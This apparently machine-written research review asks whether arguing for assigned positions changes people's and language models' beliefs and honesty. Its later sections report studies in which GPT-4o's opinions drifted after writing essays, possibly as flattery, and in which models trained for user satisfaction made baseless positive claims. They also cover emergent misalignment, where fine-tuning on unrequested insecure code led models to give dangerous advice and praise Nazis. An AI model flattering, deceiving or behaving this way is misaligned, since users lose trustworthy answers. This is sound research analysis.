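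The debating competitions offer weaker support. Before the debates, left-leaning and right-leaning debaters differed by 4.6 points in their beliefs about politically convenient facts, and afterwards by 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues take this as a sign that debating reduced partisan disagreement, but both figures are imprecise, and much of the fall could be chance. More experienced debaters also showed less bias towards their assigned side in their factual beliefs, at 4.1 points compared with 10.0 among the rest, though experience made no difference to the bias in confidence. Years of arguing for whichever side they are assigned may have taught them to keep a case separate from their beliefs, or people who could already do that may be more likely to stay in debating.

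These debaters met each motion only once, so unlike American students in the 1950s, they never argued both sides of the same question. No experiment seems to have randomly assigned students to a season of one-sided or two-sided debating and then compared their honesty. The survey results fit neither camp's view very well. Murphy worried about speakers who believe nothing they say, but these debaters came to believe a little of whatever they had to argue. The defenders expected preparation to make students fairer, but preparing one side made them less fair, and hearing the other side for an hour did not correct this.

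### A biased belief and a lie

The experiments on debaters, law students and lawyers give reason to expect harm from biased beliefs. For example, a lawyer who has spent a month building a case may sincerely tell her client that they will probably win, and the client may then pay for a hopeless appeal.

None of the main studies tested whether advocates become more willing to lie in their own lives. Participants predicted verdicts, estimated facts, judged other people and divided money between charities, but never had a chance to gain by deceiving someone.

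One of Melnikoff and Strohminger's experiments bears indirectly on the question, because it measured how advocates judged another person's cheating. Participants expected to make a campaign advertisement for or against another player, dm88, with $5 depending on the vote. They first saw dm88's results from a quiz in which players marked their own answers. dm88 had got four answers wrong, but admitted only two and claimed that the other two were right. For each answer, participants could add up to five cents to dm88's earnings for honesty or take away up to five cents for cheating. Those about to campaign for dm88 took away an average of 3.0 cents for a false claim, compared with 4.2 cents among those about to campaign against dm88.

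People were therefore more lenient towards a cheat whom they were about to promote. The comparison does not isolate the effect of advocacy, because those campaigning against dm88 were also competing with dm88 for the $5 and may have enjoyed punishing a rival. Excusing another person's lie is also different from telling one, and a lawyer might excuse a client's dishonesty but still fill in her own tax return correctly.

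## Actors, and honesty tests of people in different occupations

Lawyers and debaters come to believe some of what they have to argue, but the experiments on them did not measure whether they lie more in their own lives. Actors would be a good group to test because they spend their working lives saying things they don't mean, but no published experiment seems to have measured whether they lie or cheat more than other people. Researchers have scanned actors' brains, tested whether acting classes improve social skills, and studied how imagining another person changes the way people describe themselves. They have also used games to test the honesty of bankers, scientists and students planning their careers, though apparently not of practising lawyers.

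Even if actors were found to lie more than accountants, acting might not be the cause. People who enjoy fooling others may be more likely to become actors. Actors may also be as honest as anyone at home, but less honest when something reminds them of work, because people there expect it. Practice would be the cause only if years of performing had made them less reluctant to lie.

### Getting into character

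Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019), in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, scanned the brains of 15 actors, nearly all theatre students at a Canadian university. The actors read questions such as "Would you tell your parents if you fell in love?" and answered silently. They answered as themselves in one scan, as Romeo or Juliet in another, and on behalf of a close friend in a third. In a fourth, they answered as themselves but with a British accent.

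When the actors were in character, parts of the frontal lobe near the midline were less active than when they answered as themselves. These areas are often active when people think about themselves, so Brown and colleagues suggested that acting might involve a "loss of self". But the accent alone produced a similar, weaker drop, although the experimenters had told the actors to remain themselves. Thinking about a friend also produced part of the drop. People don't give up their identity or principles by putting on an accent, so the drop is poor evidence that actors do so when they play Romeo. The scans also covered only a few minutes of acting, and nobody measured what the actors were like afterwards.

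*Theatre-Neuroscience*, a short review, explains that actors interest researchers because they learn to combine their own thoughts and movements with a character's. In 2022 Dwaynica Greaves and colleagues reported that the brains of a few professional actors responded less strongly to hearing their own names while they rehearsed Shakespeare than when they were not acting. This effect, too, occurred during acting.

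Some actors say that a part stays with them. Suzanne Burgoyne and her colleagues interviewed student actors in the 1990s and described "boundary blurring", in which a role spilled over into the actor's own life, sometimes causing distress and sometimes personal growth. The interviews can't show how common the experience is, or whether an actor who stayed in a villain's mood after a performance also adopted his morals. Elly Konijn's surveys of professional actors suggest that many keep more distance from their characters. The emotions they reported during performances, such as concentration and tension, came mostly from the job of performing rather than from the character's situation.

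Acting classes might also make people better at deceiving, because actors practise working out what others think and feel. *Could Acting Training Improve Social Cognition and Emotional Control?* notes that many actors explore a character's history, motives and beliefs far beyond the script. In 2012 Thalia Goldstein and Ellen Winner found that children and adolescents gained more empathy from a year of acting classes than from a year of other arts classes, and that the adolescents also got better at working out what others think and feel. But the students had chosen their own classes, so those who picked acting may have been developing differently anyway. In 2018 Goldstein and Matthew Lerner randomly assigned 97 four-year-olds to dramatic games, block building or story time. The dramatic games improved the children's control of their emotions but none of the other social skills tested.

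A better understanding of other minds led three-year-olds to start lying in the hiding game described earlier, but those children had not known how to deceive anyone before. Acting students have known how for years, so a small gain in skill is little reason to expect them to lie more.

### Imagining how someone else would feel

Imagining another person can change how people describe themselves, even without any acting. Meyer, Zhao and Tamir (2019), in *Simulating Other People Changes the Self*, had 185 people recall 42 personal events, such as receiving good news, and rate on a sliding scale how good or bad they had felt. They then imagined how a friend they considered similar to themselves would feel in some of these situations, and how the average American would feel in others. Finally, they rated their own memories again.

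Their second ratings were closer to those they had given the other person. The same happened when people rated their own personality and then that of a friend or of Walter Cronkite, a former television newsreader. It even happened when people rated their own physical traits, such as how "clean" or "symmetrical" they were, and then those of a friend or the Empire State Building. The table shows the average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of the other person or thing.

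| What people rated | Compared with | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings in past events (185 people) | Similar friend | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| | Average American | 22.9 | 22.0 |
| Personality (180 people) | Similar friend | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| | Walter Cronkite | 19.3 | 18.2 |
| Physical traits (201 people) | Similar friend | 21.7 | 19.5 |
| | Empire State Building | 34.9 | 34.0 |

Meyer and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.21, 0.24 and 0.20 in partial eta squared, the share of the variation that an effect explains after setting aside other sources, such as lasting differences between people. By convention anything above 0.14 is large, but here the values reflect a consistent shift rather than a big one, since the gap closed by only one or two points.

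Some of this change may be ordinary noise in the ratings. People also rated some memories twice without imagining anyone else in between, and those ratings changed by an average of 3.0 points in either direction. Ratings changed by 4.0 points when people had also imagined the memory from a friend's point of view, so imagining the friend added about one point. Imagining the average American's point of view added no detectable change.

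People's own ratings might also have moved towards the stranger's simply because they had just marked that position on the scale. To test this, the researchers asked 168 people to consider how a stranger would feel in 28 situations. In half of these, people worked out the stranger's rating themselves, and in the rest they clicked on a rating the stranger had supposedly given. The gap between their own ratings and the stranger's fell from 10.5 to 8.9 when they had worked out the stranger's rating, but grew to 11.5 when they had only clicked on it. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had placed the supplied ratings at a set distance above or below each person's first answer, and random changes in a second answer increase its average distance from such a point.

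The shift lasted at least 24 hours, and at least 48 hours for memories of past events in a follow-up, *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* (2022). An actor who spends months imagining a swindler might therefore come to describe herself as slightly more cunning. But the effect was weaker when participants imagined people unlike themselves, and an honest actor has little in common with a swindler. The participants also never had a chance to cheat, so the experiments don't show whether a small change in how people describe themselves affects what they do.

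### Reminding bankers of their job

The best-known honesty test of working adults is a study of bankers. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but employees received their winnings only if they had won at least as much as a randomly chosen person from a pilot study. Before the tosses, about half answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them, and the rest answered unrelated questions, such as how much television they watched.

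The employees who had answered questions about work reported winning 58.2% of their tosses, compared with 51.6% for the others (p = 0.033). By the coin-toss arithmetic used earlier, the first group misreported about 16% of the tosses they lost.

The lower figure is better evidence of how bankers behave outside work. These employees had spent an average of 11.5 years in banking, yet when the questions did not remind them of their jobs, they reported about as many wins as honest people would (95% interval 48% to 56%). Their years in banking had not made them noticeably dishonest in general. Other people, asked by Cohn and colleagues to guess, expected bankers to report 64% wins, more than they expected from prisoners or doctors. The gap between that guess and what these bankers reported is a reason not to treat lawyers' reputation for lying as evidence of how honest they are.

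Questions about work had no significant effect on 133 employees from other industries, and questions about banks had none on 222 students. The researchers concluded that the culture of banking favours dishonesty. According to a University of Zurich summary, the results did not differ statistically in a further 80 employees of other banks, but the researchers had not drawn a random sample of the industry and could not generalise to all of it.

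Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, pointed out that bankers know their reputation, so a reminder of the job may bring to mind what the public thinks of them rather than what their colleagues approve of. They also questioned the comparison group, the bankers who had thought about their free time instead. Students who had not answered questions about banks reported 57.9% wins, close to the figure for the bankers reminded of their work, so the comparison group may have been the unusual one. Other bankers guessed that this group had reported 57.1% wins. Perhaps thinking about their free time made the comparison group more honest, or perhaps their low figure was partly luck.

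### The attempt to repeat the result

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, gave the same task to 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Both groups reported somewhat more wins than fair coins would produce, but reminding them of their work made no significant difference in either group.

In the larger sample, the reminder added only about 0.1 wins in ten tosses, compared with 0.66 in the original experiment. A sample of that size would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the original. The Middle Eastern sample would have had only about a two in three chance of detecting one, and the reminder may not have worked there. The researchers asked people to complete word fragments to check whether they were thinking about banking. The reminder led the Asia-Pacific bankers to think of more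 banking words, but not the Middle Eastern ones, who often completed the fragment meant for "broker" as "cooker", a local word for a stove.

The procedures also differed slightly. The top prize was about $140 instead of $200, and participants knew that the study was about norms and attitudes among professionals. About 30% of the Asia-Pacific bankers said they were familiar with this kind of research. The reminder had no significant effect on those bankers or on the others, so familiarity does not explain the result.

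The selection of banks is a bigger problem. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and that only two, both commercial banks, took part. Many worried about what the study might find, and Rahwan and colleagues expect that only banks with a sound culture agreed. The original researchers replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the least likely to volunteer. Within the two banks, at most about one employee in six completed the survey.

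This makes it hard to say that the first result was wrong about the bank where it was found. But that bank had also volunteered, and its result rests on 128 people and a p-value of 0.033. Bartoš's review of dishonesty research gives reason to distrust evidence of this kind. Together, the two studies are not good evidence that bankers in general become less honest when they think about work.

### Scientists and prisoners

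Reminders of other roles have had mixed effects. In the working paper *Do Scientists Tell the Truth?*, Drupp, Khadjavi and Voss (2021) asked 437 marine scientists to toss a coin four times for €5 per win. Before tossing, some answered questions about their work, such as where they last went for a conference, and others about their private lives, such as where they last went on holiday. Those who had thought about work were less likely to claim too many wins, perhaps because scientists associate their profession with telling the truth.

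The same researchers registered their main hypotheses and then ran a larger experiment with 864 scientists from many fields and regions. The reminder again made North American scientists more honest, but it made southern Europeans less honest. Scientists from northern and eastern Europe did not detectably exaggerate in the first place, so a reminder had little room to make them more honest. Norms may differ between these regions, but chance also tends to produce results that change direction from one subgroup to another.

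Michel Maréchal, who co-wrote the bank study, also worked on an experiment with prisoners. According to Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, inmates cheated more when reporting coin tosses if the researchers had first reminded them of their crimes. This fits the idea that people act according to whichever of their roles they have in mind. However, psychologists have had trouble repeating many findings about subtle reminders, including the one about bankers.

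### Who chooses which job

People also differ in honesty before they start work. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, invited students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen to guess dice rolls and win money for correct guesses. The students reported each guess only after seeing the roll, so they could claim to have guessed right every time. Between 14% and 17% hardly cheated, and between 17% and 23% cheated almost every time.

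Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others. Pay seems to explain part of the difference. The more dishonest students cared more about pay, and Danish civil servants earn less than people with similar degrees in private firms. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between jobs at various hypothetical salaries, higher public pay drew more of the dishonest students to public jobs.

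This study is the closest thing to an honesty game for lawyers, but it groups future lawyers with future economists and officials. The participants had not yet defended a client, so the study can't show whether practising law changes people's honesty.

In India the pattern was reversed. Hanna and Wang's *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017) found that students who cheated in a simple game were more likely to want government jobs. Among people already in public service, those who cheated more in the game were more likely to behave corruptly at work. The Harvard Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013) gives figures from an earlier version of the paper. Nurses who claimed more dice points than the typical nurse were 7.1 percent more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, and students who cheated were 6.3 percent more likely to want a government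 job.

The same career can thus attract more honest people in one country and less honest people in another, presumably because the pay and the opportunities for corruption differ. Nobody has measured whether people who want to become actors are more or less honest than others. If drama schools attracted unusually honest people, a comparison of actors with accountants could show no difference in honesty even if acting made people more willing to lie.

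### Telling the explanations apart

The Danish and Indian experiments can isolate differences in who wants a job, because the job has not yet changed the students. But the experiments measure students' career plans, and a dishonest student who wants to join the civil service may not get in.

Asking randomly chosen employees about their work tests whether thinking about the job changes how honestly they behave. The employees who are reminded of their work and those who aren't are the same kinds of people with the same experience, so any difference between the groups must come from what the questions brought to mind. The experiment can't show how employees came to associate the job with dishonesty. They may have learned the association from colleagues over ten years, or from newspapers before they were hired.

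To find out how a job itself affects honesty, researchers need to compare people who did the job with similar people who did not. Raúl López-Pérez and Eli Spiegelman found in 2012 that, in an experiment, business and economics students lied more often than other students. They used a statistical method to separate the effect of the course from differences in the kind of student who takes it, and concluded that the course probably had some effect. Their conclusion depends on assumptions about why students choose a subject, which researchers can't fully check with the data.

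Assigning people to an occupation by lottery avoids most of these assumptions. Argentina used to choose its conscripts by lot, and in 2011 Sebastian Galiani and colleagues reported that military service had made men more likely to get a criminal record later. Crime is not the same as lying, and soldiers do more than follow orders, but the kind of man who chooses to join an army cannot explain the result.

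A drama school with more good applicants than places could similarly draw lots for the last places. Two years later, researchers would give the lottery's winners and losers the same private coin-tossing task, without mentioning acting, to see whether training had changed their honesty in general. They could then remind a random half of the acting students of their training before another round, to see whether thinking about acting changed what they reported. With ten tosses each, roughly 180 lottery winners and 180 losers would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in the share of tosses reported as wins. Few schools admit that many actors in a year, so several would have to take part.

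## Language models asked for an opinion after writing an essay

Researchers can ask a chatbot for the same essay hundreds of times and compare the opinions it gives afterwards. In late 2024 a group of psychologists did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used in ChatGPT. It rated Vladimir Putin higher after writing an essay in his favour and lower after writing one against him. The ratings moved further when the prompt said that the model could choose its side. Researchers at 39 laboratories had looked for that effect of choice in students and not found it.

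### What the model reads when it answers

A language model produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and at each step it processes the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. This text is its *context window*. The model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any text, don't change during the conversation. If GPT-4o has just written 600 words about Putin's achievements, that essay is in its context window when someone asks how good a leader he is. A new conversation uses the same weights but doesn't include the essay.

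The model is a little like a student who fills in an opinion form with her essay still on the desk. She doesn't have to recall her arguments because she can read them.

### For and against Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered studies. The first used 150 conversations on the ChatGPT website. In 100 of them, the researchers told GPT-4o that they were collecting essays for a future experiment and that it could "freely choose" whether to present Putin as a good or a bad leader. In half of these conversations they added that they already had some critical essays and needed more favourable ones, and in the other half they said the reverse. In the remaining 50 conversations, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution in statistics. The choice was only apparent, because the researchers discarded and reran the rare conversations in which the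 model refused to write the essay they wanted.

The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o, "Please do not base your answers on the prior task." They asked for its "true perceptions", based on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic policies and his vision on seven-point scales. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one answer could not affect the next. They had also turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations.

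GPT-4o rated Putin much higher after writing a favourable essay (d = 2.16), and much lower after writing a critical one (d = 1.80), than after the conversations about the normal distribution.

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. Half used the same prompts as before. In the other half, the prompt specified which essay GPT-4o must write and ended with a sentence such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

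| Essay | Apparent choice | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 1.24 | 0.85 |
| About the normal distribution | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Against Putin | −1.08 | −0.91 |

GPT-4o's opinions of Putin after writing favourable and critical essays differed by 2.32 standard deviations when it had an apparent choice and by 1.76, about three-quarters as much, when it was simply following orders. Relative to the matching control group, choice increased the shift in opinion by nearly 0.3 of a standard deviation in each direction. Both increases were statistically significant (p < 0.001 for the favourable essays and p = 0.005 for the critical ones).

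Better or more positive essays don't seem to explain the effect of choice. Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity, and adjusting for those ratings hardly changed the effect.

GPT-4o's effect sizes are much larger than the d of 0.26 for students who chose to write in favour of higher fees, partly because 150 conversations with one model vary much less than 150 people do, which makes d larger for the same shift. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to praise him than after choosing to criticise him, and his impact on Russia two points higher. If each essay accounts for half of the gap, it moved the rating by 12–17% of the length of the scale, compared with about 6% for the students' fee essay. On this measure, GPT-4o shifted two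 or three times as much as the students, rather than the ten times that the d values suggest. The researchers found the same pattern with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

### Is it dissonance?

Lehr and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that favourable text makes further favourable text more likely. They called this a "context window effect" and accepted that it might account for part of the shift. But they argued that the effect should be equally strong whether or not the model had a choice, so the extra shift when it did must come from something resembling the human need for consistency, and from some counterpart of a human self.

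Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the context window is not a rival explanation, because everything a model does in a conversation depends on the text in that window, including the words "freely choose". Models often respond to details of formatting or phrasing that would mean nothing to a person, and Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that the effect of choice differs from these responses.

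They also repeated the first study three times, but in some conversations the user's message supplied the essay instead of the model writing it. They ran one repetition on the website, one through the programming interface, and one with the whole exchange in a single text, with labels showing who had written what. The ratings followed the slant of the essay every time, even when the model had not written it. Someone who has only read an essay has done nothing that conflicts with her opinions, so neither dissonance nor self-perception is needed to explain this kind of shift.

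Lehr and colleagues replied with new data that they say invalidate the evidence from these repeats. They also denied having treated the model as human, since they had written that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and that their results do not indicate sentience.

The repeats are good evidence that an essay can shift the ratings regardless of who wrote it. They are not evidence about the effect of choice, because Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay but did not compare having a choice with being given an order. The extra shift in the second study remains unexplained.

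But that study doesn't show that choice was the cause either. One prompt was polite, gave a reason for the request and mentioned both kinds of essay, while the other said "must" and "I insist". Even among the essays on the normal distribution, GPT-4o rated Putin slightly lower after the insistent prompt (p ≈ 0.08, calculated from the published averages). This could be chance, or the tone could have affected the ratings by itself. A better test would use two equally polite prompts, one offering a choice and one assigning a side, in twenty different phrasings. If choice increased the shift in nearly all of them, an accident of wording would be an implausible explanation.

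Dissonance also doesn't easily explain why choice increased the shift about equally in both directions, since someone who thinks badly of Putin can attack him without any conflict. Self-perception explains this better, although a writer with a neutral opinion might feel some conflict writing either essay.

The ratings may also have been insincere. GPT-4o may have inferred from the request that the researchers liked or disliked Putin, and matched its ratings to that view. To prevent this, the researchers told it to ignore the essay. If that instruction failed, the ratings were closer to flattery than to a change of opinion, and flattery would matter more for honesty.

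### An effect from the textbooks?

GPT-4o behaved more like the students described in old textbooks than like the students in the 39 laboratories. One hypothesis is that it learned this pattern from its training data, which would have included half a century of psychologists' writing and many descriptions of the effect of free choice. The prompt about needing more essays of one kind also closely follows the usual script for such experiments.

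Lehr and colleagues think that mimicry is the most likely explanation and that the pattern must be at least partly rooted in language. GPT-4o could have learned the pattern from psychologists' writing or from more ordinary text. In novels and news reports, people who volunteer to praise a leader usually admire him, while people who are ordered to praise him often don't. A model trained to continue such text could learn to rate Putin more favourably after choosing to praise him than after being told to. With either source, GPT-4o could show the effect even if real people do not.

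One experiment suggests that having read about the effect isn't enough for a model to reproduce it. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 play the participants in simulated versions of three classic experiments, including the one with the dull pegs. The characters' attitudes changed only when the researchers had the model answer a series of questions based on a particular theory, such as whether the character's beliefs and actions conflicted. This took a lot of manual adjustment, and it worked for dissonance, self-perception and a third theory, so it doesn't show which is right. Gemma 2 was also speaking for invented characters, whereas GPT-4o was giving its own ratings.

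*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how to test the hypothesis. Bose gave models several famous psychology experiments, sometimes naming the experiment in the prompt and sometimes presenting it as a routine task. He used both the textbook materials and invented ones with the same structure. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge the length of a line after hearing others give the same wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group unless the prompt named the experiment, in which case it did so 83% of the time with lines and 39% of the time with strings of invented symbols. Two Llama models hardly ever followed the group with either prompt.

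In Bose's study, using a familiar procedure without naming it was not enough to produce the textbook result. This counts somewhat against the textbook hypothesis, because nobody told GPT-4o that it was in a dissonance experiment. But Bose did not test essay writing, and a different model may need less of a hint.

Researchers could apply the method to essays by varying the leader (real or invented), the cover story (usual or unfamiliar) and whether the model has a choice. If GPT-4o was reproducing a known experiment, the effect of choice should shrink when the cover story is unfamiliar and grow when the prompt mentions cognitive dissonance. If it had instead learned from ordinary writing that volunteers mean what they say, the effect should persist with an unfamiliar story. The researchers could also tell the model, falsely, that people change their opinions more when they are ordered to write,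 and see whether the effect reverses.

If the leader were invented, the essay would be the model's only source of information about him, so a large shift in opinion would be reasonable. When Bose suggested a number before asking for an estimate, the suggestion did not affect gpt-oss-120B's answers to general-knowledge questions, but when the quantity was invented, the model gave almost exactly the suggested number. The researchers would have to give every group the same balanced profile of the leader first, and then look only at the difference between the groups that chose which essay to write and those that were told.

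### Newer models and longer conversations

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the choice experiment on the leading models of 2026. Newer models still respond to features of a conversation that should not matter. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* reports that GPT-4o rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last, and that GPT-5.2 did the same to a much smaller extent.

Some models may also be especially easy to persuade with their own arguments. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), models tried to change the verdicts of models acting as judges. In most conditions, Claude Opus swayed judges from its own model family more often than other judges, by 15 to 57 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, the difference was smaller and sometimes went the other way. So who wrote an argument may matter after all, perhaps because a model's arguments suit the way it reasons.

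*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of how opinions drift within a conversation. The researchers asked models a question, gave them a task and then asked the question again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds. In another, a model read long political texts. The researchers also had the models choose actions that implied a position, to see whether behaviour changed along with the stated answers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the position changed.

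| Model | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable, because the debates used questions on which models often disagree and the reading task used different questions. Models also sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again, and Geng and colleagues did not subtract such changes from the figures. Each debater also read its opponent's case, so the debates don't isolate the effect of arguing.

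When one model tried to persuade another, stated answers changed mostly in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* also found that the opinions of most of the models it tested drifted after only a few messages.

The drift does not always depend on relevant arguments. Grok 4 changed its position on 90% of a small set of political questions after reading conservative texts. When the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question, the figure was still 90%. This is hard to explain as learning from evidence. It fits the view that the general slant of a text carries over into what the model writes next.

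A model ought to revise its first answer if it has just read a sound argument against it. *BeliefShift* (2026), a set of tests for long conversations, therefore tries to distinguish revisions based on evidence from drift under conversational pressure.

### When the conversation ends

Geng and colleagues asked their questions straight after each task, so they could not say whether the drift would fade later in the same conversation. It should disappear completely in a new conversation without the earlier text, because writing the essay does not change GPT-4o's weights. A student who has defended higher fees, by contrast, keeps any change in her views when she goes home.

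The effect can outlast a conversation if something carries the text forward. A memory feature may copy notes about the essay into later chats, and an agent that works on one project for days may keep rereading what it wrote at the start. In both cases the model is responding to text, so deleting the text should remove the effect. If a company trains the model on the conversation, though, the training changes the model's weights and can affect how it answers people who have never seen the essay.

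## Training language models on requested falsehoods

Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on chosen examples, can affect every later conversation, unlike an essay in the context window. A company might fine-tune a model to write better adverts, villains or debating speeches, and the examples would include many false or one-sided statements that someone had requested.

In experiments, models trained on bad answers that nobody asked for sometimes behave badly in unrelated conversations too. When the training prompts ask for the bad answers, this mostly disappears on ordinary questions, but some of it can come back if a later prompt resembles the training data.

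### What fine-tuning changes

Each training example pairs a prompt, x, with an answer, y. Training adjusts the weights to lower

−log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y after reading prompt x. If that probability is 20%, the expression equals 1.61, and if it is 90%, the expression equals 0.11. Lowering it therefore makes the answer more probable.

Suppose a training example pairs the prompt "Write a false advert for this kettle" with the answer "It boils in two seconds." Training on it makes the model more likely to produce that falsehood after that request. The training data contain no sincere question about how long the kettle takes to boil, so the training objective doesn't specify how the model will answer one. But the model uses the same weights to produce both answers, so training on the advert can also change its answer to the sincere question.

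A toy model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Its score for giving a false answer is a when someone asks sincerely and a + b when someone requests a falsehood, and it gives a false answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Training only on requests raises a and b by the same amount, because the probability of a false answer to a request depends only on their sum. The table shows two versions, both trained until they give a false answer to 95% of requests.

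| Version | Requested, before | Requested, after | Sincere, before | Sincere, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores requests at first (a = −5, b = 0) | 0.7% | 95% | 0.7% | 26% |
| Mostly follows them already (a = −5, b = 7) | 88% | 95% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The first version has much more to learn, and half of the change goes into a, which also controls its sincere answers. The second needs only a small adjustment. If the training included honest answers to sincere questions, they would push a back down. Real models have billions of weights and can separate the two situations in many other ways, so researchers have to measure how far the falsehoods spread.

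### Human mechanisms and possible counterparts

Dissonance requires a person to hold a belief, notice that their words conflict with it and dislike the conflict. The training formula has no term for that conflict, but it changes a model's weights more when the model gave the text a low probability. A normally truthful model gives falsehoods a low probability. An instruction to lie raises that probability and so reduces the change, a little as $20 gave the Stanford student an excuse. To test whether anything besides probability matters, researchers could train the model on the same essays after prompts that offer a choice and prompts that give an order, selecting prompts that make the essays equally probable. If training with the choice prompts still shifted the model's later opinions more, probability would not explain the difference.

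Biased search depends on some reasons coming to mind more easily than others. Fine-tuning a model on essays for higher fees could have a similar effect by making arguments about bursaries more probable whenever fees come up. If so, essays full of reasons should shift the model's opinion in a new conversation more than bare statements of support do. But reasons may not be necessary. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports changes in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, for example in how much they expected to be treated badly. A reaction doesn't have to contain an argument, so this looks more like Bem's self-perception than biased search.

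Shared reality requires a listener whose judgement the speaker trusts and who seems to agree with her. A model trained on finished texts has no such listener. Researchers could follow each slanted description with a reply in which the listener either recognises the person described or doesn't, and later ask the model for a neutral description. An effect like the one in Cologne would appear only where the listener had recognised the person.

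Training on users' ratings comes closer to having a listener. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after two Llama models were trained for user satisfaction, they made positive claims in 84.5% of cases where the truth was unknown, up from 20.9%, and in 67.9% of cases where the truth was negative, up from 11.8%. These figures don't show that the models had lost track of the truth, which the memory tests in Cologne measured in people.

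Practice seems to help people mainly with the lie they have rehearsed. A model doesn't need the same effort to hold back the truth, but fine-tuning does make a rehearsed lie more probable. Researchers could train a model to write a false advert, then ask it for that advert, for an advert for a new product, and a sincere question about the new product. If only the adverts contained more falsehoods than before training, the model would have gained a skill without becoming less honest.

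The fading-emotion explanation assumes that an unpleasant feeling holds people back from lying and weakens with repetition. Nobody has shown that models have such a feeling, but chatbots do have a restraint, since developers train them to refuse some requests. If training on harmless lies made a model refuse fewer requests for harmful lies, that would resemble the loss of restraint in people. The penny-jar experiments give little reason to expect this from requested lies, because lies that helped only someone else did not grow with repetition.

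Role norms have the closest counterpart in language models. Bankers may associate their job with a way of behaving, and fine-tuning can similarly tie a model's behaviour to a *system prompt*, an instruction that a company places before the conversation. One would then expect the model to lie when the prompt describes a role like the one it learned in training, and to answer honestly otherwise.

Fine-tuning is also much more intensive than writing an essay. A student writes for five minutes and then returns to ordinary conversation, whereas a training set can contain 6,000 falsehoods and nothing else. The student also remembers being given the task, while training leaves only a change in the model's weights. On the other hand, developers can include an explicit request for the falsehood in every example, mix in honest answers, and restore the old weights if the result is bad. The model also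 has no salary or reputation to gain by repeating a requested lie.

### Insecure code, with and without a request

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes that nobody had asked for, without warning the user. The models then gave dangerous medical advice, praised Nazis and answered factual questions falsely. The researchers called this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to much broader bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

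In the control most relevant here, Betley's team kept the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Because the code was the same in both datasets, the change in the request must have made the difference. The researchers suggested that a legitimate request explains the insecure code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

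Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated this control with GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment*. They asked open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had other models judge the answers. GPT-4.1 gave hardly any misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions were placed inside a note about preparing materials for a class, even though the note said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. One such answer was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, so the note alone was not responsible. With the note, only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned.

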